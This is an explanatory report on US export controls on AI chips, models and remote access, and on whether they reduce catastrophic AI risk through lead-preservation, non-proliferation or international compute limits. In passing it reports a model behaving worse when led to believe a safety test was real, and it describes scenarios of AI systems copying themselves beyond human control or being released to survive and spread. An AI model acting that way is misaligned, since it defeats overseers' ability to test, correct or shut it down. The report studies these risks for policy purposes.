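# US export controls on AI chips and models, and the risk of an AI catastrophe

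## What the United States controls, and what counts as catastrophic risk

US export controls on artificial intelligence are federal rules about who may buy the specialized chips that AI systems run on and the equipment for making those chips. More recently, the rules have also covered companies that rent the chips in someone else's data center and users of certain AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first of these rules in October 2022, targeting China, and has changed them every year since.

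The first rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), is about how advanced chips and supercomputers could help China modernize its military. The same chips train and run the most capable AI models, which many people fear for reasons that have little to do with any one country's military. They worry that a model might help someone kill millions of people, or that an AI system might escape human control. Some of them think that restricting chips gains time, keeps dangerous systems in few hands, or gives governments a basis for an international limit on AI. Others think that it makes a race with China more dangerous, or that it costs a great deal and achieves little. Because BIS wrote the rules for another purpose, any claim that they lower or raise the risk of a catastrophe needs a separate argument.

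### Three routes to a catastrophe

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or lasting loss of human control. Lost jobs, censorship, surveillance and lost export markets, however serious, count only if they lead to one of these outcomes. The three routes to these outcomes are misuse, loss of control, and war between great powers.

One catastrophic risk is misuse, in which someone uses an AI model to make a biological weapon or to attack the computer systems that hospitals and power grids depend on. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, gives the example of a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could supply protocols and troubleshooting that let non-experts design and produce weapons at low cost. Training a frontier model (one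 at or near the highest capability reached so far) takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, so limiting compute limits how many developers can build one.

A loss of control can happen without anyone meaning to cause harm. A developer builds a system that pursues goals other than those the developer intended, and the system is so capable, or has copied itself so widely, that people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Compute matters because training such a system takes a large cluster of chips, and running each copy also takes chips.

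AI may directly cause a smaller share of the deaths in a war between great powers than in any other kind of AI catastrophe. A government that expects AI to give its rival a decisive military advantage may attack before the rival gains it. Automated weapons and planning systems may also escalate a crisis faster than leaders can follow. Compute limits how much military AI each side can build and run, which gives both sides a reason to fight over the supply of chips.

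Chip controls would have to do something different on each route to catastrophe. To prevent misuse, they would have to keep capable models away from everyone who would misuse them, and a single stolen or published model can defeat that effort. The risk of losing control of an AI depends much less on a developer's nationality than on how careful it is, so keeping chips from China helps only if it slows the whole field, reduces the number of developers who might lose control, or leaves more careful developers in the lead. The effect on the risk of war depends a good deal on how the other government interprets the policy. A chip shortage may weaken its military but also convince its leaders that waiting will only make their position worse.

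### Why AI needs special chips

An AI model is a program that puts its input through a long series of mathematical operations. Its output depends on the model weights, billions of numbers that determine how much each operation counts. A new model's weights are useless until it is trained. The Bureau of Industry and Security's AI Diffusion Rule describes training as feeding the model large quantities of data while an optimization algorithm repeatedly evaluates the output and adjusts the weights, until the output is good. The trained weights are the valuable part. Developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, or competitors can work them out, but whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model without repeating the training. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights.

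Nearly all the arithmetic involved is one simple step, multiplying two numbers and adding a third, repeated an enormous number of times. An ordinary processor does comparatively few of these steps at once, while an AI chip does thousands. Stacks of very fast memory next to the processor, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), supply the numbers.

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that has become a common unit for counting compute, is rated at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one H100 would need about 3,200 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, a round number for a very large run. Ten thousand of them would need a little under four months, and longer in practice, because chips in a cluster spend part of their time waiting for data. Developers therefore train on large clusters, and the clusters are growing because, according to the agency,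 leading developers increase the scale of their largest training runs by several multiples each year.

Running a trained model takes the same kind of arithmetic as training it. For each word or word fragment the model produces, the chip has to multiply by all the weights again, or a large share of them. One answer takes very little computation compared with training, but millions of users, or thousands of copies of a model working on their own for days at a time, can occupy as many chips as training did. A shortage of chips therefore limits both how capable a model a country's developers can train and how many copies anyone there can run.

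BIS concluded that it could regulate the spread of advanced AI by regulating chips, because advanced AI needs large clusters of them. But if a dangerous capability that once needed tens of thousands of chips comes to need only a few hundred, a rule about large clusters will no longer cover it.

### How an export control works

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The core of the EAR is a list in which BIS describes each item by its technical properties, gives it a number (3A090 for advanced AI chips), and states which destinations a seller needs a license for. Shipping an item out of the United States is an export, sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and passing it to a new user within a foreign country is an in-country transfer. Each of these can require a license, so a chip stays under US rules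 after it leaves the United States.

Whoever wants to ship the item applies for a license, and BIS reviews the application with other agencies, including the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The outcome depends mostly on the review policy BIS has set in advance. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the license unless the applicant can show why the sale should be an exception. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the buyer, quantity and use without a default answer. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless they find a reason to refuse it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) applied the presumption of denial to advanced chips bound for Macau and for Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. It applied the presumption of approval to most other destinations on its list.

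Much of the effect of these defaults is on whether companies apply at all. In January 2026 BIS moved one class of chips for China, Nvidia's H200 and its equivalents, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It expected the change to add about 100 applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default (Federal Register, 2026). A count of rejected applications would therefore understate what a presumption of denial prevents.

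A license requirement can depend on who the buyer is as well as where the chips are going. Since November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country has needed a license for advanced chips wherever it operates, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore faces the same requirement as its parent in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated this rule in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS also keeps an Entity List of organizations subject to special license requirements, and it restricts certain end uses, such as supercomputers in China. End-use rules depend on what the seller knows, and under the EAR a seller "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true.

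Controls limited to goods made in America would catch few AI chips. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but a factory in Taiwan makes them, and a shipment from Taiwan to Shanghai never touches US soil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls such shipments through the foreign direct product rule. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the Export Administration Regulations cover certain foreign-made items if the maker used American technology, software or tools. Since chip factories around the world use American design software and machinery, that includes nearly every advanced AI chip. BIS writes a separate version of the rule for each combination of item, destination, end user or end use that it wants to reach, so the rule does not cover everything made with American tools. In October 2022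 it added versions for advanced chips and for supercomputers. In December 2024 it added one for foreign chip-making equipment, including machines whose only American connection is an essential component, such as a chip, that nobody could produce without US technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also move fast. The 2018 statute exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and wait for comments, and it put most of the rules on AI chips into effect before asking for comments. When companies complained, BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chip-making equipment and stockpile parts. The exemption also lets a later administration remove controls just as quickly.

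### How the rules measure a chip

To write a license requirement for "advanced" chips, BIS needs a number. The main one is total processing performance, or TPP. Chip makers count one multiply-and-add as two operations, and BIS follows them:

TPP = 2 × (multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the numbers)

For the H100, twice the multiply-and-add rate is 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The formula multiplies by bit length because operations on shorter numbers take less work. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones therefore gets the same score at both lengths.

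A chip falls into the most tightly controlled class, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by chip area) is at least 5.92. The second test covers small, dense chips that a buyer could combine into a large system. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, and later chips exceed it by more. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at about 36,000 and the B300 at about 54,000.

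TPP measures arithmetic and leaves out memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, but runs big models better because its memory is larger and faster. BIS has partly made up for this with separate limits. The January 2026 rule, for example, caps memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

Because TPP is a sum of operations, it can also be added across chips. A thousand H100s total 15.8 million TPP, and BIS can use the same unit to set a limit for a whole data center or country.

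### Four things to control

Chips are the obvious starting point for export controls because they are physical objects, a frontier model requires thousands of them, and the foreign direct product rule brings nearly all advanced chips under US law.

A country that cannot buy chips can try to make them, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also controls the equipment and memory used in chip production. Its December 2024 rule restricted more kinds of manufacturing equipment and, for the first time, certain high-bandwidth memory. In the rule, BIS tied these controls directly to Beijing's wish for an "independent and controllable" semiconductor industry.

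The third possibility is remote access, the use of chips in someone else's data center over a network. The law on this was unclear for years. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. On that reading, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in Malaysia. In May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned suppliers to treat training AI models for companies from arms-embargoed countries as a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence use. A license requirement for data centers that provide large amounts of compute to such companies came only in November 2026.

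The government can also control the models themselves, by restricting the export of their weights or restricting who may use a model that stays on its developer's servers. BIS included a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models in the AI Diffusion Rule, but never enforced it and withdrew it in November 2026. In June 2026, BIS restricted one company's models through an is-informed letter. With such a letter, BIS can require a single company to get a license for a specified item without issuing a general rule.

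| Date | What BIS did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment for China |
| October 2023 | Redrew the chip thresholds; covered more countries, and firms with a Chinese parent anywhere |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making equipment |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing of chips, and a control on model weights |
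| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Opened sales of H200-class chips to China to case-by-case review |
| June 2026 | Restricted one company's models by letter |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access; rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

In May 2025, BIS gave up only the worldwide system that the Biden administration had added to the chip controls in its last week. It kept the older controls, including the license requirements for China, most of the Middle East and firms with a Chinese parent. The worldwide system formally ended on November 19, 2026, when the remote-access rule took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS still kept two pieces of it: the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, and a license exception for companies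 that develop, produce or store such chips and are outside the arms-embargoed countries.

### The tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule never worked as intended, but it is the most complete attempt so far to decide where frontier AI may be developed. Its premises were that any shipment abroad carries some risk of theft or diversion, and that Chinese companies had been buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It therefore required a license for every destination, with exceptions in three tiers.

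The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could generally obtain the most advanced chips there without a license if they certified that they met certain conditions. The bottom tier consisted of the D:5 countries and Macau, for which the presumption of denial remained.

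Every other country fell in between and faced limits measured in TPP. A single recipient could take up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*. Larger orders counted against a national allocation for 2025 to 2027. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* gives the default as 790 million TPP per country, or roughly 50,000 H100s. A government could as much as double its allocation by making satisfactory security commitments to Washington. Data center operators that accepted stricter security conditions could get "validated" status and build more. American and some allied operators could get a single approval for sites worldwide if they kept at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain partner countries.

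BIS intended to let middle-tier countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier". The 1,700 chips that a recipient could buy in a year without a license would need nearly two years at full rated speed to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. A full national allocation in one cluster would need a little over three weeks. The caps would not have stopped a determined middle-tier country from training a model that was enormous by the standards of early 2025, but they would have kept it behind developers whose clusters continued to grow, as the drafters expected those clusters to do.

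### What the rules say they are for

Under the Export Control Reform Act, BIS may restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential to the detriment of US security, that could lead to the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, or that would undermine US foreign policy, which under the act includes human rights. The act also states that national security requires American leadership in science and technology. That goal sometimes conflicts with restricting exports, because each lost sale reduces the revenue of the companies responsible for that leadership.

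The United States justified its October 2022 controls by what the Chinese state might do with AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security later said it had determined that foreign military and intelligence services would use AI to plan and manage logistics faster and more accurately, and to run autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It also feared that AI would improve calculations for designing weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and support mass surveillance of citizens. In 2023 the bureau gave much the same list. These uses bear on the war route to catastrophe and on misuse by a state. Surveillance is a grave harm but falls outside catastrophic risk.

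By the end of 2024, the reasons for the controls also included the danger that AI could help people develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that December that AI requiring high-bandwidth memory could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts to develop WMD" and support powerful offensive cyber operations. The AI Diffusion Rule repeated the point a month later and credited it to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) included both dangers among the risks of powerful AI in the wrong hands. A press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security did the same, specifying chemical and biological weapons.

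That closely matches the misuse route, but the controls are less well suited to it. Chip licenses depend on the buyer's country and corporate parent, while a lone non-expert planning to use a pathogen doesn't need to buy a data center. Such a person would use a model that someone else had trained and then published, leaked or failed to secure. Even under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS required no license to export open-weight models. The controls therefore affect this person only indirectly, by reducing the number of developers who could train and release a dangerous model.

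The stated purposes of the controls barely mention loss of control. The AI Diffusion Rule again comes closest. In it, BIS argued that a staged spread would allow time to study the dangers of each new generation of models and develop safeguards before the strongest weights and biggest clusters reached the rest of the world. BIS also quoted an October 2024 presidential memorandum saying that AI systems without sufficient protections could cause harm even without malicious intent. This reasoning would fit a concern about runaway AI, but the AI Diffusion Rule is the only rule in the series that BIS declined to enforce.

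The stated reasons for the 2026 rules are narrower. In the Federal Register, the reason for the January rule is American technological superiority and leadership in AI, with conditions to keep sales to China from reducing supply for customers in the United States. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on the November rule, describes the aim as closing a way around existing restrictions while promoting American technology worldwide for legitimate commercial use. Neither aim is a safety aim as such. An American lead might give developers time to be careful, but they might use that lead to move faster instead.

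On war, BIS has been fairly consistent since 2022 in treating a stronger Chinese military as the danger and trying to counter it by restricting chips. That aim concerns the balance of power, so a control could fully achieve it by leaving China's armed forces short of compute, while the chance of war could still rise or fall depending on how Beijing responded to the shortage.

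## The case that controls buy time and keep dangerous systems in fewer hands

People who defend chip controls as protection against an AI catastrophe have two arguments, which they often treat as one. The first is about lead, or how much earlier one developer or country reaches a capability than another. If Chinese developers have fewer chips, their models will be weaker or come later, and American developers can slow down and test their systems without falling behind. The second is about proliferation, the spread of a dangerous technology to more people. If fewer people can build or run a dangerous model, there are fewer chances for one of them to misuse it or lose control of it.

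The argument for preserving a lead concerns a single rival state, while the non-proliferation argument is mostly about terrorists and small governments. The two are easy to confuse because both are reasons to keep chips from somebody, but they depend on different assumptions.

### Why a shortage of chips might produce a lead

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued at length that the controls help preserve a lead over Chinese developers. He has an obvious interest in this argument, because Anthropic competes with the developers that the controls hold back, but he gives enough detail for others to check his reasoning.

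In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched an American reasoning model and seemed to have cost much less. Because DeepSeek did this while the controls were in place, it was fair to ask what they were achieving. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they now mattered more than before.

Amodei's reply starts from the observation that models get steadily better as developers use more compute to train them. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20 percent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent, and a $100 million model solves 60 percent. If someone discovers how to train twice as efficiently, the 40 percent model costs only $5 million. Amodei says that developers spend the savings on a bigger training run, because a smarter model is worth so much. An efficiency gain therefore gives everyone who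 learns of it a better model for the same money, and whoever has the most chips stays ahead. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability was falling about fourfold each year, and he thought DeepSeek's low costs were roughly what that trend would predict.

Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. Amodei doesn't believe the controls were designed to stop purchases on that scale. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but $10 billion is hard to hide, and $100 billion is harder. His position is therefore consistent with China having 50,000 chips, but a few million would refute it.

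That essay argues for keeping the United States and its allies ahead of China in power. If China gets millions of chips, Amodei expects a "bipolar" world in which both countries have powerful AI systems and China, with its large industrial base, may pull ahead militarily. If it doesn't, he expects only the United States and its allies to have them for a while, and since AI can help build better AI, that temporary lead might become lasting. He does not argue in that essay that anyone should use the lead to be careful.

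### What a longer lead would pay for

Amodei connected export controls to safety soon afterwards, in an interview with Schneider (2025) for the podcast and newsletter *ChinaTalk*. Schneider asked how someone who had warned about an AI race came to support a policy of staying ahead in one. Amodei said he worried most about a race in which the two countries were evenly matched at every stage. Neither would then have much reason to hold back, given the technology's economic and military value. Amodei agrees with opponents of American safety laws that China will jump ahead if the United States slows down.

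He therefore wants to change the situation that makes them right. Holding a rival back keeps a country ahead and gives it more time to be careful, whereas going faster uses that time up. He suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its systems safe and still be in front.

In Amodei's example, the leader is 24 months ahead, spends six months on safety, and keeps an 18-month lead. With a lead of six months, the same pause would leave nothing. An export control that delays China by a year adds twelve months to the lead, but the leading developers, or the government that regulates them, still have to decide how much time to spend on safety.

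Export controls by themselves delay the second country to build a dangerous AI system, not the first. If American developers continue at full speed, the first such system will arrive when it would have anyway, or a little sooner if they get the chips that would have gone to China. That first system may matter most for the risk of losing control of an AI.

Amodei described the plan more fully in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He considers it hopeless to stop AI or slow it substantially, because authoritarian governments would carry on, but he thinks "a slight moderation" is possible. Democracies would deny autocracies chips and chip-making equipment for a few years, which would give democracies a "buffer" to build powerful AI more carefully. American companies would still be racing one another, so he also wants a common legal framework for them. A company that is two years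 ahead of China but two months ahead of its nearest American competitor can delay only about two months without losing its lead, unless a law imposes the same pause on both companies. He had told Schneider that such a law was possible among Western companies, whereas no authority could impose one on both the United States and China.

The extra months would go to research on making models behave predictably, examining their internal workings, and monitoring them in use. Amodei gives a good example of why developers can't trust a clean result from the usual tests. In some of Anthropic's safety tests before release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested. When researchers there altered a test model's internal state so that it treated the situation as real, its behavior got worse. Building better tests takes time, but Amodei doesn't estimate how much risk six more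 months would remove.

He also thinks the opportunity is short. He and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, have argued that the best chips from the Chinese electronics company Huawei are substantially less capable than Nvidia's, and that China may be unable to make enough of them. But he told Schneider that China would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, and that he wanted policy to focus on the period from 2026 to 2030 at the latest. In a note to the 2026 essay, he doubts that controls can hold China back for "anything more than a few years".

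The same reasoning leads him to worry most about chip-making equipment, because a country that has it can keep making chips. He worries next about the chips themselves, which a developer can use to train one model after another. When he spoke to Schneider, he was less worried about rented chips, since the provider can cut off the customer at once, although the customer keeps any model it has already trained. He still thought large-scale rental would have to end eventually.

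Part of Amodei's case falls outside catastrophic risk. He fears that the Chinese Communist Party could use AI for surveillance and repression so thorough that Chinese citizens could never escape it. That is relevant to this report only to the extent that it leads to war, and he does think that a state with much better AI than its neighbors might conquer them.

### The premises of the argument from lead

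For the controls to lower catastrophic risk in this way, all of the following have to be true:

1. Chips remain decisive. A developer with few of them cannot use better methods to match one with many, at least on the capabilities that matter.
2. The controls keep China's total supply low enough, counting legal purchases, smuggled chips, rented chips and chips that China makes itself.
3. The dangerous capabilities arrive before China can make enough chips of its own.
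4. Chinese developers cannot close the gap in some other way, for example by stealing model weights or by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
5. The leading developers spend part of the lead on safety, and no competitor at home profits by refusing.
6. The time they spend makes their systems safer.

None of these premises is far-fetched, but if each had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 26 percent of the time. That figure understates the argument's strength a bit, because the premises are not independent and most of them can be partly true. A leaky control, for example, might still produce a lead of several months. But the fifth premise has to hold at least in part, because if nobody uses any of the lead to work on safety, even a ten-year lead won't lead to more care.

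Even with all six in place, a Chinese government that feels cornered may take less care with safety or prepare for war, which could add more danger than American caution had removed. Amodei concedes that the plan "may be futile". In a later essay, he puts chip controls among the policies that "preserve optionality" and says that these are "not enough".

### The argument from non-proliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for keeping dangerous AI from terrorist groups and small pariah states, which it calls rogue actors. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data. A superpower can deter another superpower by threatening to retaliate, but rogue actors are less predictable, so the paper proposes limiting what they are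 able to do.

Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people by their count and injuring more than 5,000. Amodei, who shares the worry, adds that the cult also tried and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola, although the man in charge of the work had training in virology. He argues that people with the skill to release a plague usually have a career, a disciplined character and a lot to lose, while people who want to kill at random usually lack the skill. A capable model, he says, could take such an unskilled person through the work step by step and solve problems along the way.

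A toy calculation shows why the number of people with access matters so much. Suppose that each holder of a dangerous model has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a catastrophe, by malice or by accident, and that these chances are independent. With N holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is:

1 − 0.999^N

If each holder has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 1 percent with ten holders, nearly 10 percent with a hundred, and 63 percent with a thousand. The one in a thousand figure is invented, and real holders would differ so much that a few reckless ones might account for most of the risk. Still, someone can favor restrictions on these grounds without believing that any particular country is wicked. The same reasoning applies to loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a single person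 could release a capable AI agent without safeguards and tell it to survive and spread.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes securing the chips, securing the model weights, and building safeguards into publicly available models. It aims to treat chips the way "we treat enriched uranium". A seller would apply for a license that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could skip the license if they reported every resale and relocation. Inspectors would visit data centers to check the chips against the declared inventory and verify that obsolete chips were no longer in use. Software on each chip could estimate the chip's location from signal delays and disable the chip if it was in a forbidden country.

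This would be much more thorough than the current American rules because inspectors would track each chip for its whole life. The authors do not expect it to catch every smuggled chip.

### How far chips resemble uranium

Bomb-makers need fissile material, such as highly enriched uranium, which is hard to produce and which governments have tracked for decades. AI chips are similar in that they are physical objects an inspector can count, and they come from very few places, even by nuclear standards. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the governments that coordinate their nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. A few governments acting together could therefore apply export controls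 to nearly the whole supply.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the effect of more compute on a model's capability with the effect of more fissile material on a bomb's yield, and cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95 percent between training compute and scores on standard benchmarks. This is good evidence that compute matters a great deal, but weaker evidence that a country with half the chips will have noticeably worse models. A correlation across models of enormously different sizes can be very high even if one model used several times as much compute as another that is equally good.

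Belfield estimated that, if the trends of 2024 continued, a frontier training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 operations, tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of power, after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. No terrorist group could do that, with or without export controls. Because cost already keeps most actors out of frontier training, the controls can add protection mainly against wealthy governments and anyone who needs only a medium-sized cluster.

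The comparison also breaks down for inspections. Hardly any civilians need highly enriched uranium, so an inspector who finds some in an undeclared building has learned a lot. But businesses and universities worldwide use AI chips for ordinary work, so an inspector who finds a thousand of them still doesn't know what they are computing.

The compute required for a given capability shrinks over time, while the amount of fissile material required for a bomb depends on physics and changes little from year to year. If costs fall fourfold each year, as Amodei guesses, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.6 million in three years. A stock of chips that is too small to be dangerous now may be dangerous by then. Belfield says significant improvements in algorithms, or in training across scattered sites, would make his own proposals "much less motivating".

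The greatest difference between AI models and nuclear weapons is that people can copy a finished model's weights but not the uranium in a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this. They describe public weights as "irreversibly proliferated" and want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

They also aim only to protect model weights from well-funded terrorists and from employees who might leak them on principle. They think keeping out the best intelligence services would take years and drive away many of the foreign researchers on whom American companies rely. That may be an acceptable compromise for non-proliferation, but it is a serious concession for the argument based on America's lead, because if China could steal American weights, it would not have to train an equivalent model. The chip shortage would then limit only how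 many copies it could run.

### The premises of the argument from non-proliferation

This argument also depends on several things at once:

1. Building a dangerous model takes more chips than rogue actors can buy, rent or steal, and the requirement does not fall too fast.
2. Everyone who can build such a model keeps its weights secure and unpublished.
3. Companies that offer the model over a network can stop customers from using it to make weapons.
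4. The controls exclude someone who could otherwise have afforded to build or run such a model, and who would have added to the risk.
5. Governments use the delay to strengthen their defenses.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe non-proliferation as "not a permanent solution" to malicious use. They hope it will give governments time to stockpile protective equipment and make power and water systems harder to attack. Amodei's buffer is also meant to buy time, but for developers to test.

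The second premise seems the weakest, because it has to hold for every capable developer in the world, including Chinese companies. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model. Nobody has shown that R1 could cause a catastrophe, but a company willing to publish one model may well publish a more dangerous one later. Partial success is also worth less here than in the argument from lead. A control that stops half of the chips it targets may still gain some months, but ten developers who guard their weights don't protect anyone from an equally dangerous model that an eleventh publishes.

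### Where the two arguments part

Even if the controls worked perfectly and set China back by two years, they would not stop a terrorist from using a model whose weights an American company had published. If the model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the terrorist could download it and run it on a few chips.

Amodei treats the two dangers separately. He recommends keeping chips from China as a defense against a state that might use AI to seize power. His recommendations against bioterrorism are safeguards in the models, transparency laws followed by stricter ones if the evidence supports them, and better protection against disease; they do not include chip controls. He explains that an actor has to overcome everyone else to seize power, so the strongest actors are the ones to watch. Causing destruction may take very little strength, so that threat comes from the many small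 actors.

If China tracked its own chips as strictly as Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to, terrorists would find it harder to get any, but the American lead over China would not change. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for something like this, which would make China a partner in non-proliferation as well as a destination for smuggled chips. They point out that after the Soviet Union collapsed, Washington helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons, because loose weapons material threatened everyone.

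If the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese developers, slowing those developers also delays when a terrorist can download a model of a given capability. That delay ends as soon as anyone else, including an American company, releases an equally capable open-weight model.

The two sides disagree outright about a large lead. Amodei would like only the United States and its allies to have the most powerful systems, at least for a time. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state that tried to monopolize such systems would provoke an attack. A rival would fear that the leading state might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and have the rival at its mercy. The rival would therefore try to wreck the project first. It would begin with spying, then corrupt the training process, then launch cyberattacks on the data centers' cooling or power supply,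 and as a last resort bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and expect the fear of sabotage to delay superintelligence, their term for AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

They oppose unrestricted chip sales to China. They criticize people who would let anyone, including adversaries, buy chips, and their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that sends its chips on to China. But they also write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". If that is true, Beijing might use sabotage, or even force, to prevent the two-year lead that Amodei would like to use for safety.

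## The case that controls make international limits on AI possible

Some supporters of chip controls care less about keeping the United States ahead of China than about making it possible to stop any dangerous AI project, including an American one. Unlike a delay imposed on China alone, a limit on every developer would also slow the leading one, so it could do much more to reduce the risk of losing control of an AI. It would also remove some of the motive for sabotage, because neither government would be letting the other pull ahead.

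The American rules don't include an international limit on AI. Supporters of this case think the rules are useful because most advanced chips are still in data centers that governments can find, and officials already have the legal power to decide who gets the next ones. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should keep these abilities while they can. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. People who don't think AI is too dangerous today can still accept his argument if they think governments might later decide that it is and want to be able to act.

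### Why compute is easier to govern than the rest of AI

Much of this thinking goes back to Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, who gave four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than data, algorithms or trained models:

1. It is detectable. Training a large model often takes thousands of specialized chips in a big data center that uses a great deal of power.
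2. It is excludable. A seller can keep a physical chip from a buyer, whereas it is much harder to keep an algorithm or a set of weights from anyone.
3. It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and operations, as BIS does with TPP.
4. Few firms make it. A handful of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits.

Belfield, one of the co-authors, adds their estimate that only about 1 in 400,000 chips is a cutting-edge AI chip. A government could therefore monitor these chips closely without monitoring phones and laptops.

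These properties fit the training of a frontier model quite well, but smaller jobs less well. A finished model running on a few chips is hard to detect, and a government can withhold a chip only from someone who doesn't have it yet. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that even at a huge site, power use alone can't distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation.

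### From today's rules to a treaty

To turn export controls into an international limit, a government would first have to know where the chips are. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement starts by giving every advanced AI chip a unique number and recording each transfer in a registry, from the factory until the chip is destroyed. He thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, its manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappeared, its last recorded holder would be responsible for it, and auditors would check the registry at random.

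Random checks can catch large-scale smuggling without much work. If smugglers had diverted 10,000 of a million registered chips, auditors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The auditors would need to choose the chips themselves and give little warning before they arrived.

The next problem is finding out what the chips are doing. Ansari points out that cloud companies already record much of this for billing, including how many chips a customer used and for how long. Programs trained on data from computing clusters have recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested these programs against customers who disguise their work, and a customer can split a job among several providers.

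Governments would then have to agree on a cap. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide ban on training runs above a set amount of compute. They prefer capping compute to waiting for tests of dangerous capabilities, because nobody can test for a danger they haven't thought of. An expert panel would lower the cap as algorithms improved, for example when a new model matched an older one with less compute.

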